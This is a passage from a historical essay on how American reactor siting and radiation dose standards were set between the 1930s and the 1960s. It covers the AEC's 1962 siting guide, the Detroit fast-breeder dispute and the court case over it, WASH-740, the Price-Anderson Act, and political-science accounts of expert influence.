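- At the edge of the exclusion area, a person who stayed for the first two hours of the accident would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- Around it lay a low population zone, with few enough residents for the authorities to evacuate or shelter them. At its outer edge, the same dose limits applied to someone who stayed until the whole radioactive cloud had passed.
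- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the edge of the low population zone.

The 25-rem figure came from the American radiation committee, which had advised that a radiation worker could receive that much once in a lifetime, in an emergency, and not have it count against later exposure. Nobody had set a similar figure for the thyroid. Charles Dunham, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, discussed the question with the Safeguards Committee in March 1961, and Mazuzan and Walker describe the 300-rem figure as "completely arbitrary". J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued for 150, because radiation experts set the thyroid limit for workers at six times the whole-body limit, while the draft rule's thyroid figure was twelve times its whole-body figure. The AEC kept 300. It explained in a footnote to the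 rule that both numbers were reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable emergency doses for the public.

The town distance guarded against accidents worse than the maximum credible accident. Its multiplier of one and a third also had little scientific basis. The AEC explained that for several projects it had already evaluated, the extra distance gave roughly the protection it wanted and matched current practice.

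### The committee's doubts about numbers

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected to putting any figures in a regulation, though it did not dispute Beck's. In *Reactor Site Criteria*, its October 1960 letter to McCone, the committee wrote that no experiment could yet prove such numbers correct and that they would give "a false sense of positiveness". It also feared that applicants would stop offering new ideas, or stop looking for unforeseen drawbacks in a site once the AEC had approved it. The committee itself used an assumed release of fission products much like Beck's, and called the reasoning behind it "admittedly loose".

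They proposed that Beck's staff publish their method in technical journals, where it would count only as informed opinion. In December 1960, at a commissioner's request, the committee's chairman, Leslie Silverman, set out its principles in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* (Silverman, 1960). The committee held that everyone outside the site should have a reasonable chance of escaping serious injury in a credible accident, and that even the worst possible accident should not kill a catastrophic number of people. Silverman gave numbers only as examples.

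One of his examples was a limit of 4 million person-rem on the total dose to everyone affected. The committee had compared this to the dose a million people receive from natural radiation during their reproductive years. At the modern estimate of about 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, it would cause about 2,000 deaths. This was the nearest anyone came to saying how much harm the public should tolerate in an accident, but the rule did not include it. The AEC promised to study the subject further.

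Beck admitted that his boundaries were partly arbitrary. But applicants then had no published guidance, and he thought an imperfect method was better than an undefined one. He also expected numbers to encourage research, because companies would try to "beat the system" by showing that their own reactors were safer than the standard assumptions.

The committee's reservations irritated McCone, who was anxious to avoid a congressional inquiry. In early 1961, two committee members negotiated with Beck and his superior, Harold Price. The document became a guide instead of a rule. The "evacuation area" became the less alarming "low population zone", and the phrase "maximum credible accident" disappeared, although the calculations still depended on the concept. One member complained that the text was now labelled both "criteria" and a "guide". The committee agreed to publication, and the draft came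 out for comment on 11 February 1961.

### What the industry changed

The draft drew thirty-four formal comments, most of them from utilities and reactor manufacturers. The commenters generally wanted some guidance and welcomed reference doses. Their main complaint was that the draft relied too much on distance and gave too little credit to safety equipment. Atomics International, a manufacturer, wrote that the key to caution was "reactor design, not reactor location". Companies that hoped to build near cities had an obvious interest in this view. The view also had some merit, because good equipment can stop an accident from releasing radioactive material, while distance only dilutes what has already escaped. But distance still offers some protection when the equipment fails.

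The companies also disliked an appendix with a sample calculation, which they thought would become a requirement. Members of the Atomic Industrial Forum's safety committee told Beck that the draft gave too many openings to "intervenors", people who formally oppose a plant in a licensing case. The Forum then rewrote the whole document. Japanese officials were worried because their country had little land to spare and friendly nations tended to follow American guidance.

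The AEC copied whole sections of the Forum's version word for word. It moved reactor design to the top of the list of factors and removed the sample calculation. It kept the town distance, which the Forum had wanted to delete, and explained in a new paragraph that the criteria reflected American conditions. The AEC published the text in the *Federal Register* on 12 April 1962 as an "interim guide" and invited applicants to argue for other considerations.

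### How the calculation worked

The AEC published the sample calculation separately as Technical Information Document 14844 (TID-14844), *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962). The calculation assumed that the accident released into the containment all the noble gases (such as xenon), half the halogens (which include iodine) and 1 percent of the solids.

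Iodine-131 in a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts illustrates the method. After long operation, the core holds about 25 million curies of iodine-131 (the curie is a unit of radioactivity). The method assumes that half enters the containment and half of that sticks to surfaces, which leaves about 6.3 million curies in the air. The containment leaks 0.1 percent of its air a day, so about 520 curies escape in two hours. The method also assumes a light wind that never changes direction and hardly disperses the cloud. A person standing one kilometre directly downwind breathes in about 0.00013 curies, which gives the thyroid about 190 rem. Other forms of iodine raise the total to about 355 rem. This exceeds the limit of 300 rem, so DiNunno and colleagues put the boundary slightly farther out, at 0.67 miles, or just under 1.1 kilometres.

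Most of the assumptions were cautious. Shifts in the wind alone might reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50 if the leak went on for days, and filters and sprays inside the containment might reduce it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. DiNunno and colleagues concluded that people would probably receive doses many times lower than the calculated ones, provided the containment stayed intact. If it failed at the start, the consequences would be "many orders of magnitude" greater, because the assumed leak releases only one part in 12,000 of the airborne material in two hours.

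The next table shows the distances, in miles, that the 1948 formula and the 1962 method give for five reactors. The actual distances are in brackets.

| Reactor | Thermal megawatts | Exclusion radius, 1948 formula | Exclusion distance, 1962 method | Low population zone, 1962 method | Distance to nearest large town, 1962 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 630 | 7.9 | 0.50 (0.50) | 7.4 | 9.9 (14.0) |
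| Indian Point | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 (0.30) | 7.0 | 9.4 (17.0) |
| Yankee | 485 | 7.0 | 0.42 (0.50) | 6.3 | 8.4 (21.0) |
| Pathfinder | 203 | 4.5 | 0.29 (0.50) | 3.4 | 4.6 (3.5) |
| Elk River | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 (0.23) | 1.5 | 2.0 (20.0) |

For the larger reactors, the low population zone of 1962 reached almost as far as the exclusion area of 1948. The experts had decided that people could live seven miles from a reactor, even though the land might not be free of danger, if the containment was sound and they could be evacuated in time. Inside the exclusion area, which was now much smaller, the operator could put the land to other uses. Commonwealth Edison leased the land in Dresden's exclusion area for growing corn, according to minutes from an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards meeting.

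Elk River now passed by a hundredth of a mile, partly because the committee had insisted on more land and partly because the assumptions had changed. The cooperative had assumed that all the iodine would enter the containment air, while the 1962 method assumed that a quarter of it would remain in that air.

DiNunno and colleagues wrote that their method was meant to give distances "roughly reflecting current siting practices". Mazuzan and Walker likewise find the rule consistent with earlier decisions. The match was loose, since five of the fifteen reactors that DiNunno and colleagues listed fell short of at least one calculated distance. Because the AEC had fitted the method to sites it had already approved, agreement with those sites could not show that they were safe. The rule made the experts' past judgements visible and gave later applicants an explicit method to argue about.

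The committee was right that the numbers would change. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor under the same dose limits, the exclusion distance rose from 0.42 miles in the 1960 draft that Silverman's committee reviewed to 0.53 miles in an early 1961 draft of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria*, and to 0.67 miles by March 1962. McCullough's worry about sanctity also proved sound, since the "interim" guide remains in the federal code. The copy on the legal website FindLaw still refers readers to TID-14844 for a sample calculation.

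### The pressure vessel

The siting calculations assumed that a reactor's pressure vessel would not shatter. The vessel holds the core and its cooling water, anchors the main pipes and supports the control rods. If it shattered, fragments might pierce the containment. The Safeguards Committee explained the assumption in its October 1960 letter. It required the parts that held the pressure to run at temperatures above the point where steel turns brittle, so its members were "more confident, but not certain" that the metal would tear rather than shatter.

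People had used boilers and pressure vessels for more than 150 years, and most states and cities had adopted ASME's boiler code as law. An engineer designing a reactor vessel in the 1950s could start from forty years of tested rules about steel, welds and pressure, but Beck had no widely accepted body of engineering knowledge on siting.

Even so, the special committee that ASME formed in 1955 took eight years to produce the nuclear section, which came out a year after the siting rule. Fields told the Joint Committee in 1956 that the AEC hoped to develop similar codes for other reactor equipment. In 1960, a working group under Beck studied the whole field of reactor safety and advised against trying to standardise reactor designs or components yet. But it asked for established siting rules, even if they had to be somewhat arbitrary.

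## Were these standards really made before politics?

Politicians were fighting over atomic energy before the AEC even existed, but not yet over safety standards.

The first political fight over atomic energy was about who would control it. In the autumn of 1945, supporters of the May-Johnson bill, which implied military control, hoped to push it quickly through Congress. Atomic scientists and others protested and demanded longer hearings. Senator Brien McMahon's special committee drafted a rival bill, and after months of bitter argument Congress settled on a civilian commission with a military liaison committee. The debate had little to do with how much radiation a worker could safely receive or how far a reactor should be from a town.

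Ten years later the parties were fighting over who should own power reactors. Democrats feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would develop cheap atomic power first, and the Gore-Holifield bill would have ordered the AEC to build several prototype power reactors itself. President Eisenhower's administration wanted private companies to build them. The Senate passed the bill in July 1956, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191. Holifield raised safety, since he wanted reactors on isolated government land, but most of the debate was about public versus private power. Less than two weeks after the House vote, the AEC licensed a private company to build a reactor that its own safety advisers would not vouch for.

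### The reactor near Detroit

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, led a group of companies called the Power Reactor Development Company. It planned a 100-megawatt power plant at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo.

The plant was to be a fast breeder. Most reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons that cause fission to about one mile per second. A fast reactor leaves them at several thousand miles per second. Some of the spare neutrons turn uranium-238, a poor fuel, into plutonium, a good one, so a breeder can make at least as much fuel as it consumes. The coolant is liquid sodium, which carries off heat very well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

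Engineers had little experience with such machines. The AEC had a small one in Idaho, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, and its behaviour was worrying. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction weakens as the core gets hotter. Under some conditions, the chain reaction in the Idaho reactor grew stronger instead.

On 29 November 1955, scientists there ran a test to find out more. They knew the fuel might melt, so they started at low power before cutting the flow of coolant. When it was time to stop, the operator misunderstood the signal and began lowering the control rods with a slow motor. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown within two seconds, but part of the core had melted. Analysts later concluded that the heat had bent the fuel rods and strengthened the reaction.

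Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor of engineering and applied physics, led the Safeguards Committee's review of the Detroit plan. The full committee met on 3 June 1956, and McCullough sent the AEC its opinion on 6 June. The committee had no facts or calculations to show that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could run it there without danger to the public. It asked for three things:

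- proof that the new design could not share the Idaho reactor's instability;
- evidence that the containment would survive if melting fuel fell together and restarted the chain reaction;
- faster work on a larger experimental breeder, which the AEC did not expect to run until 1959.

The committee also thought it "impossible to say" whether the answers would arrive by the time the company wanted to start up.

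The letter was a compromise. As Mazuzan and Walker recount, Brooks told the AEC's staff that the members agreed on the conclusions but differed on how likely the experiments were to provide the assurance they wanted. He put his own confidence at "about 95%", and some colleagues' at "as low as 50%". A few wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Even Brooks worried about the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, which could be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

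Brooks also thought the committee should take the most conservative position on the hazard and leave the commissioners "to decide what probability of an accident they are willing to accept", given the national importance of the programme. This division of labour is sensible, but outsiders can hold the commissioners to account only if they know what the experts advised.

### A confidential letter

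On 28 June, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee while arguing for more research money.

Senator Anderson, then chairman of the Joint Committee, demanded a copy of the letter. The AEC sent one in July and asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for the letter, and the AEC refused.

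The AEC's staff argued that advisers would be less frank if they expected publication, and that outsiders would misread a single letter from a long exchange. These concerns were reasonable, but Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, had already given the company a copy in mid-June, so it could read the warning while the state's governor could not. In October the AEC released the letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

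By then the permit was two months old. Price had told the commissioners on 1 August that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were, but not on the chances of solving them. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety, but he feared that waiting would delay "a very important program". Murray voted against the permit, while the majority insisted on calling it "conditional" because the company would need a separate licence to operate.

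McCullough told his committee that the AEC had not gone against its advice and had tied the project to the research it wanted. The commissioners had done roughly what Brooks said they should do. Anderson complained that they had done it behind closed doors, and he accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings.

### The unions go to court

On the day the AEC announced the permit, Anderson and Holifield met Leo Goodman, a labour official, to discuss how to fight it. On 31 August three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing.

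The unions had mixed motives. They supported public power, and one internal memo called the time "ripe to expose" a permit that showed Strauss relaxing safety to make a point about private enterprise. Walter Reuther, head of the United Automobile Workers, said publicly that the only question was whether the reactor was safe. Both concerns were probably sincere. The unions also supported atomic power, which no organised movement yet opposed.

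The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and was the first public examination of a reactor's safety. In December 1956, Price had warned AEC consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC later narrowed the warning, but no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, built his case by questioning the AEC's advisers instead. Four members of the Safeguards Committee told him that they stood by the letter of 6 June, although research had advanced since then.

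The technical argument was narrow. Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised the company, testified that tests at low power would reveal any instability long before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict, one of the committee's more cautious members, agreed that such tests could work, but first wanted to know why the Idaho reactor had been unstable. Reporters had crowded into the opening session, but few were left by August.

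The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, while construction went on. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal. The majority held that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. They added that Congress had not meant to allow a reactor near so many people without "compelling reasons". The two judges had in effect written a siting standard while the AEC's experts were still drafting theirs.

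The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling a year later, by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, so the AEC could wait until the operating licence to make its definitive finding on safety. It also held that the AEC did not need compelling reasons to approve a reactor near a large city. Justice William O. Douglas objected that once a company had spent millions on a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

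The justices did not rule on whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, told Anderson that under the law only the AEC could decide this question, so it could make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

The experts eventually got their data. By October 1962, fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union had been running for some time, and so had two new cores in the Idaho reactor. That month, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* withdrew the earlier reservations and supported operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat, one two-hundredth of the power the company eventually wanted. Four years later, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, much the kind of surprise Brooks had feared.

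### How bad could an accident be?

While the Detroit case went on, Congress was deciding who would pay for a disaster. Private insurers had offered about $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than they gave any other industry. Utilities and manufacturers said this was not enough. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that without government protection his company would stop work on the Dresden plant.

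The AEC asked for unlimited cover because it had no sound basis for choosing a ceiling. Anderson wanted a figure that would not alarm colleagues worried about the budget. His staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

Anderson also asked the AEC for a proper estimate of the damage. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did most of the work, and the AEC received the study in March 1957. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known by its document number, WASH-740, estimated the damage from three accidents at a hypothetical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts about 30 miles from a major city. The ranges in its estimates mainly reflect the weather and the size of the escaping particles.

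| What escapes from the containment | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None likely | None likely |
| The gases and iodine, and 1 percent of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

Estimates of property damage in the worst case ranged from $500,000 to about $7 billion. Even the highest was not an upper limit, because worse combinations of weather and bad luck were conceivable.

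Estimating the likelihood of such an accident was much harder. Some reactor experts refused to give a number. Those who agreed put the yearly chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. The study warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

It used them anyway, in an illustration. If 100 reactors were running, the most pessimistic estimate was right and each accident killed 3,000 people, there would be one accident every thousand years, or an average of three deaths a year. Each American at the time would then have had roughly a one in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year, compared with about one in 5,000 for a car accident. The arithmetic is fair, but the comparison leaves out that all 3,000 deaths would come at once and in one place, which people might reasonably care about.

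Strauss told Congress that the study showed experts thought a major accident very unlikely. Holifield read the same study and saw a government liability of several billion dollars. The Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, kept the $500 million. Private insurance brought the total to $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst-case property damage. If damages exceeded that total, victims would have to share the $560 million or hope that Congress voted for more. In 1965, when utilities were planning much larger plants, an update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

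### What Congress changed in 1957

After the Detroit permit, Anderson had told his staff to study three reforms: a public hearing on every reactor, publication of all safety reports, and a separate agency for regulation. The AEC opposed them all. Officials said that hearings would cause delay and that published reports would be less candid. They also said a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good scientists, since the best ones wanted to work where the research was.

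Anderson dropped the proposal for a separate agency for the time being and attached the other reforms to the Price-Anderson bill, which the AEC badly wanted. The AEC gave way, and Eisenhower signed the bill on 2 September 1957. The act made the Safeguards Committee a statutory body and required it to review every application for a power or test reactor and publish its report. It also required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application.

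Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the AEC to license any reactor that the committee had advised against. The House overwhelmingly rejected this. It had trouble keeping a quorum during the debate, and most members were content to leave atomic energy to the Joint Committee.

The reforms did not specify how safe a reactor had to be. They let outsiders see and question the experts' judgements, but the experts still made them. Mazuzan and Walker point out that Anderson was partly trying to help the industry, because he thought it would grow faster if the public trusted the licensing process.

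The claim that technical communities set the standards before political contest began holds for the early dose limits and the first siting formula, but not for the siting rule of 1962, which the AEC wrote under pressure from the Joint Committee and while the Detroit case was in the courts. Even when politicians were involved, they mostly argued about secrecy, procedure and ownership, and seldom proposed safety standards of their own. The fallout hearings of 1957 were a partial exception, since they dealt directly with what risk was worth taking.

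### Was "safe enough" ever a technical question?

One reason for the quiet may be that people took the standards to be science. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, came to think that some of the most important questions were not scientific. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he called them "trans-scientific", meaning questions of fact that people can put to science but that science cannot answer.

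One of his examples was the effect of small doses of radiation. The limit then in force allowed groups of the public an average of 170 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem). If harm is proportional to dose, 150 millirem should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Checking this directly, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 8 billion mice.

Reactor accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers can list the ways parts might fail and combine the failure rates into an estimate, such as one accident per reactor every 10 million years. But they cannot prove that the list is complete, and to test the estimate they would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg distinguished this from questions that science can settle. All experts accept that there would be a catastrophe if all the safety rods in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine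 tripped and nothing else intervened. But qualified people disagree about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and no practical experiment will settle the matter.

Weinberg also counted some questions of value as trans-scientific. This stretches the term, since no experiment could settle those questions, however many mice it used. A letter to the journal that had published the article, also titled *Science and Trans-Science* and probably by Harvey Brooks, similarly asked Weinberg to separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet.

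The distinction fits the Detroit case well. Scientists could not explain in June 1956 why the Idaho reactor had become unstable, but they largely could by 1962. The likelihood of a meltdown at Lagoona Beach was a trans-scientific question in Weinberg's sense. More research would not have settled whether the people of Detroit and Toledo should run that risk so that the country could have breeder reactors sooner, because that was a question of value. Other standards, including the 1948 dose limit and the 300-rem figure for the thyroid, involve the same mixture of questions.

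On this view, "safe enough" was never a purely technical matter. Engineers can fairly reply that someone still has to make the judgement, and that making it cautiously takes expertise. An engineer who is unsure how a new alloy will behave makes the part thicker than it probably needs to be, but has to know a lot about alloys to decide how much thicker. Nobody without training in reactor physics would have thought to ask whether the reaction in the Detroit core might speed up as the core grew hotter. Weinberg partly agreed. He thought scientists had knowledge related to the unanswerable questions, and that they should use it to bring some discipline to the debate and say plainly where their science stopped.

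The reply shows that experts must help set safety standards, but not that they should set them alone. Knowing how to be cautious doesn't tell them how much caution other people would want. The Safeguards Committee's members had the same training and data, yet they disagreed about whether the Detroit reactor needed a remote prototype first.

Experts are not always the cautious ones, either. Until shortly before Weinberg wrote, Soviet engineers built pressurised-water reactors without containment because they were sure their cooling systems would not fail badly enough to need it. American reactors had more safety equipment. Weinberg thought this was an advantage and credited it partly to the public's insistence on joining the debate.

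## What allowed experts to take the lead?

If "safe enough" was never purely technical, expertise alone cannot explain why the experts had so little competition. Seven conditions may have helped them. Two concern what the experts could show, and the other five concern whether anyone else could take part or wanted to.

### What the experts could show

Radiation visibly injured people who worked with it, and once specialists had a unit of exposure, the roentgen, they could recommend a limit that hospitals could check. However, they usually could not measure the damage from small doses.

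Reactors had no comparable record of injuries, but their reviewers had an agreed method for imagining the worst accident. An applicant might dispute how much iodine would leak from a containment, but both sides accepted that they had to calculate it. People using the same method could still reach different answers, as members of the Safeguards Committee did over the Detroit reactor.

### Who else could take part

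Few organisations worked on reactors, and the government paid for most of them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and the plants that produced or used it. Mazuzan and Walker note that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed this monopoly, despite having fought big government all their careers. Anyone who wanted to learn about reactors usually had to work for the Atomic Energy Commission or one of its contractors.

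The same act created a category of secrets called "restricted data" and required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors. Secrecy about weapons had an obvious purpose, but the habit spread to safety advice, including the Safeguards Committee's letter on the Detroit reactor.

A shortage of trained people made the field even smaller. This was one reason Congress left a single agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and it may help explain why the unions that opposed the Detroit reactor found no atomic expert to testify for them.

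Low public attention is a less straightforward condition, because Americans were fascinated by the atom even though hardly anyone followed the question of how far a reactor should be from a town. In the first year after the war, newsreels showed the bomb tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. John Hersey's *Hiroshima* became a best-seller, and so did *No Place to Hide*, the diary of a doctor who had monitored radioactivity at Bikini. *Newsweek* described ideas for atomic power plants in the home and tiny generators wired to clothing to keep the wearer cool.

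People also had few chances to question the experts. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, told a workshop that hearings on new reactors were rare at first because the law did not require them, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022). Wellock calls the years from 1950 to 1970 the era of "trust the experts". He describes that trust as a general assumption of the time and does not claim that anyone had established it.

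In Congress, a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, handled the subject. It favoured the technology, and most other members of Congress were content to leave the matter to it. When Congress later abolished the Joint Committee, it divided the work among committees whose members were less friendly to the industry, according to *Uranium Triangle* (2022). But the Joint Committee did not always support the AEC, even though it supported nuclear power. Senator Anderson forced the AEC to publish its safety reviews because he wanted the industry to grow.

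The evidence is weakest for the last condition, an industry that wanted predictable rules. Companies resisted the first siting criteria and later accepted guidance mainly on their own terms. They pushed much harder to limit their liability for an accident, which suggests they wanted predictable costs more than predictable safety rules.

### Three standards compared

Experts wrote the standards under different conditions, so comparing a few of them helps show which conditions the experts did not need.

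| Condition | First dose limits, 1934 | Reactor siting rule, 1962 | ASME's nuclear vessel code, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Yes, at high doses | No, only calculated doses | Yes, from long experience of boilers |
| Agreed worst accident | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| Few organisations, mostly government-funded | Few, but mostly professional societies | Yes, though private companies had entered | No, industry volunteers took part |
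| Restricted information | No | Partly, until 1957 | No |
| Low public attention | Yes | Declining | Yes |
| Favourable congressional committee | Did not exist | Yes, and it pressed for the rule | No direct part |
| Industry that wanted rules | Equipment makers took part | Wanted guidance but resisted fixed distances | Yes, and it helped write them |

The dose limits and the vessel code show that experts could lead without secrecy, government money or a friendly congressional committee. In both cases they had years of practical experience, and few outsiders were interested. The siting rule was based on much less experience and depended on more of the other conditions. Perhaps secrecy and a friendly committee made up for what the experts did not know, but three standards are too few to establish that.

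### Haas on epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas wanted to explain how governments manage to cooperate on problems that their leaders do not understand. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue, gives much of the credit to "epistemic communities". These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Their members share four things:

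- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field;
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid;
- a common policy project, in which they apply their skills to those problems.

Experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain, often after a crisis. Leaders cannot tell what a decision would lead to, and may not know which decision would serve their own interests. They turn to experts, whose explanation of the problem rules out some of the options. If those experts then take posts in agencies and advisory bodies, their views can continue to shape policy after the crisis is over.

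Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from professions, whose members share training but not a policy goal, and from government agencies, which mostly protect their missions and budgets. Interest groups have a common goal but no shared beliefs about causes. As a test, he suggests that if new evidence undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

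The radiation committees come close to passing Haas's test. When evidence from genetics undermined the idea of a harmless dose, the American committee stayed in the debate but dropped the idea. Its 1948 limit spread quickly to other countries, which is the kind of coordination Haas set out to explain. The AEC, which had a reactor programme to protect, looks more like the agencies he describes.

According to Haas, some leaders consult experts because they want support for a decision they have already made, or someone to share the blame if it goes wrong. But he thinks these experts may still push policy in a direction the leaders did not intend. For example, Lewis Strauss requested a National Academy of Sciences study to calm fears of fallout, but it also publicised the geneticists' warnings.

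A group of experts can succeed without agreeing on everything if a government wants what the group has to offer. In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that the Americans who developed the theory of nuclear arms control were in several factions, held together by common ground against their rivals. The US government chose their ideas as the basis for talks with the Soviet Union, which led to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Similarly, the AEC easily accepted the radiation limit of 5 rem a year because its own plants already met it.

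The two fields also shared some people. Hans Bethe, who testified for the company behind the Detroit reactor, and Robert Bacher, the only scientist among the first AEC commissioners, both sat on the first President's Science Advisory Committee. Several of the arms control experts worked through that committee.

Haas's account is hard to test, because it is much easier to find experts who agreed with a policy than to show that the policy would have been different without them. Haas recommends comparing places where an expert community was active with places where it was not. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that researchers had mostly studied groups of scientists, one case at a time.

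### Balogh on experts and the state

In *Chain Reaction* (1991), the historian Brian Balogh asks how the United States came to depend so heavily on experts after the Second World War, how they turned their authority into political power, and why they lost much of it in the 1970s. He worked from the AEC's internal memoranda.

Balogh starts with a government that already employed expert advisers, rather than with leaders who need advice, as Haas does. The war had brought professionals into federal administration, and Balogh calls the result the "proministrative state". Its nuclear experts had money and standing but few customers for civilian reactors, so they had to help create the demand. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, made a similar point in 1963, when he reflected that a determination to prove the atom had a peaceful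 use had led to excessive advocacy.

Balogh thinks expertise also broke up this system. As the field grew, it split into specialities, and people who studied reactor safety had different priorities from people who built reactors. At first they could argue inside the AEC. Later, other agencies, universities and local governments had their own experts, and the arguments moved outside the AEC. Experts had some of their political power because they were scarce, so training more of them weakened it. By Haas's figures, the government alone employed about 124,000 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,000 in 1983.

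### Baumgartner and Jones on policy monopolies

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focus less on what experts know than on how powerful industries come to be defeated. *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their 1991 proposal for the book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), treats civilian nuclear power as a "policy monopoly". In such a monopoly, a small group of officials and interested companies controls an issue, and the issue's favourable public image discourages others from interfering.

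Other political scientists call a group like this an iron triangle. *American Nuclear Energy Policy, 1945–1990* (Friedman, 1991) describes it as specialists in the executive, Congress and private business who meet often, use the same sources of information and think alike. According to Baumgartner and Jones, such arrangements begin when people are enthusiastic about a new technology and let its supporters design the institutions. They can last for decades, but may collapse quickly once the technology's public image worsens and opponents find a court, a state government or another congressional committee that will listen.

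To test this, the two compared nuclear power with seven other issues, including pesticides, tobacco and child abuse, over periods of 50 to 80 years. They measured press attention using the *New York Times* and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles. They took data on Congress and its hearings from the Congressional Information Service, and tracked the growth of interest groups through a directory of associations. They deliberately kept the analysis simple, plotting each trend over time and looking for changes in attention that came before changes in policy. This can show which changed first but cannot prove that one caused the other.

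Public enthusiasm may have protected the nuclear experts as much as indifference did, because people who expected electricity "too cheap to meter" had a reason to leave the promoters of nuclear power alone. This supports Baumgartner and Jones, and "low public attention" doesn't account for it. But they overstate how uniform the early mood was when they write that Americans in 1955 were "convinced". Mazuzan and Walker find that hopes for the atom balanced the fears of the first postwar years without overshadowing them. Baumgartner and Jones can reply that every issue has competing images and that the public tends to concentrate on one at a time.

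### Which account fits best?

The Detroit reactor dispute fits all three accounts, so it is a poor test of which is right. The experts disagreed and politicians settled the matter, as Haas would expect. The dispute started among the government's own experts and spread when a commissioner read their letter to a House subcommittee, which fits Balogh. The unions then looked for a friendlier forum, as Baumgartner and Jones would predict, and briefly found one in the appeals court.

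The dose limits of 1934 are a better test of these accounts. The AEC, the Joint Committee and the nuclear industry did not yet exist, so neither a policy monopoly nor Balogh's postwar state can explain the limits, but Haas's account can. Haas's account explains reactor safety less well than Balogh's or Baumgartner and Jones's, because the government decided to develop atomic power before anyone had much experience of reactor safety, and the institutions that promoted the technology also chose and paid the experts who judged it.

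Cohen and Lichter reported in *Nuclear Power* in 1983 that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy, even though activists, citizens and the media had gained much of the influence over decisions. If public authority depended mainly on agreement among experts, these experts should have kept it. This favours Baumgartner and Jones, though it does not refute the other two. Experts who support nuclear power may still disagree about a particular safety system, and a few well-qualified dissenters may be enough to open a debate.

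### Merit or exclusion?

One way to separate the merit of the experts' work from their privileged access is to ask whether they would still have led if outsiders had had the same documents, money and chance to be heard. They probably would have on the dose limits and the vessel code, because other specialists could repeat a measurement or test a weld. The agreed accident method also had merit once the AEC published it, because a critic could change an assumption and recalculate the distance.

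Restricted information fails this test. The government's monopoly mostly fails it too, although few private companies would have paid for the early research. The Joint Committee is a mixed case, because concentrating the work among a few members let them learn a difficult subject. Roger Pielke, who writes on science policy, points out that in 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended a joint intelligence committee on the same model. Low attention and enthusiasm are weak evidence of merit or its absence, because people can neglect a good standard as easily as a bad one.

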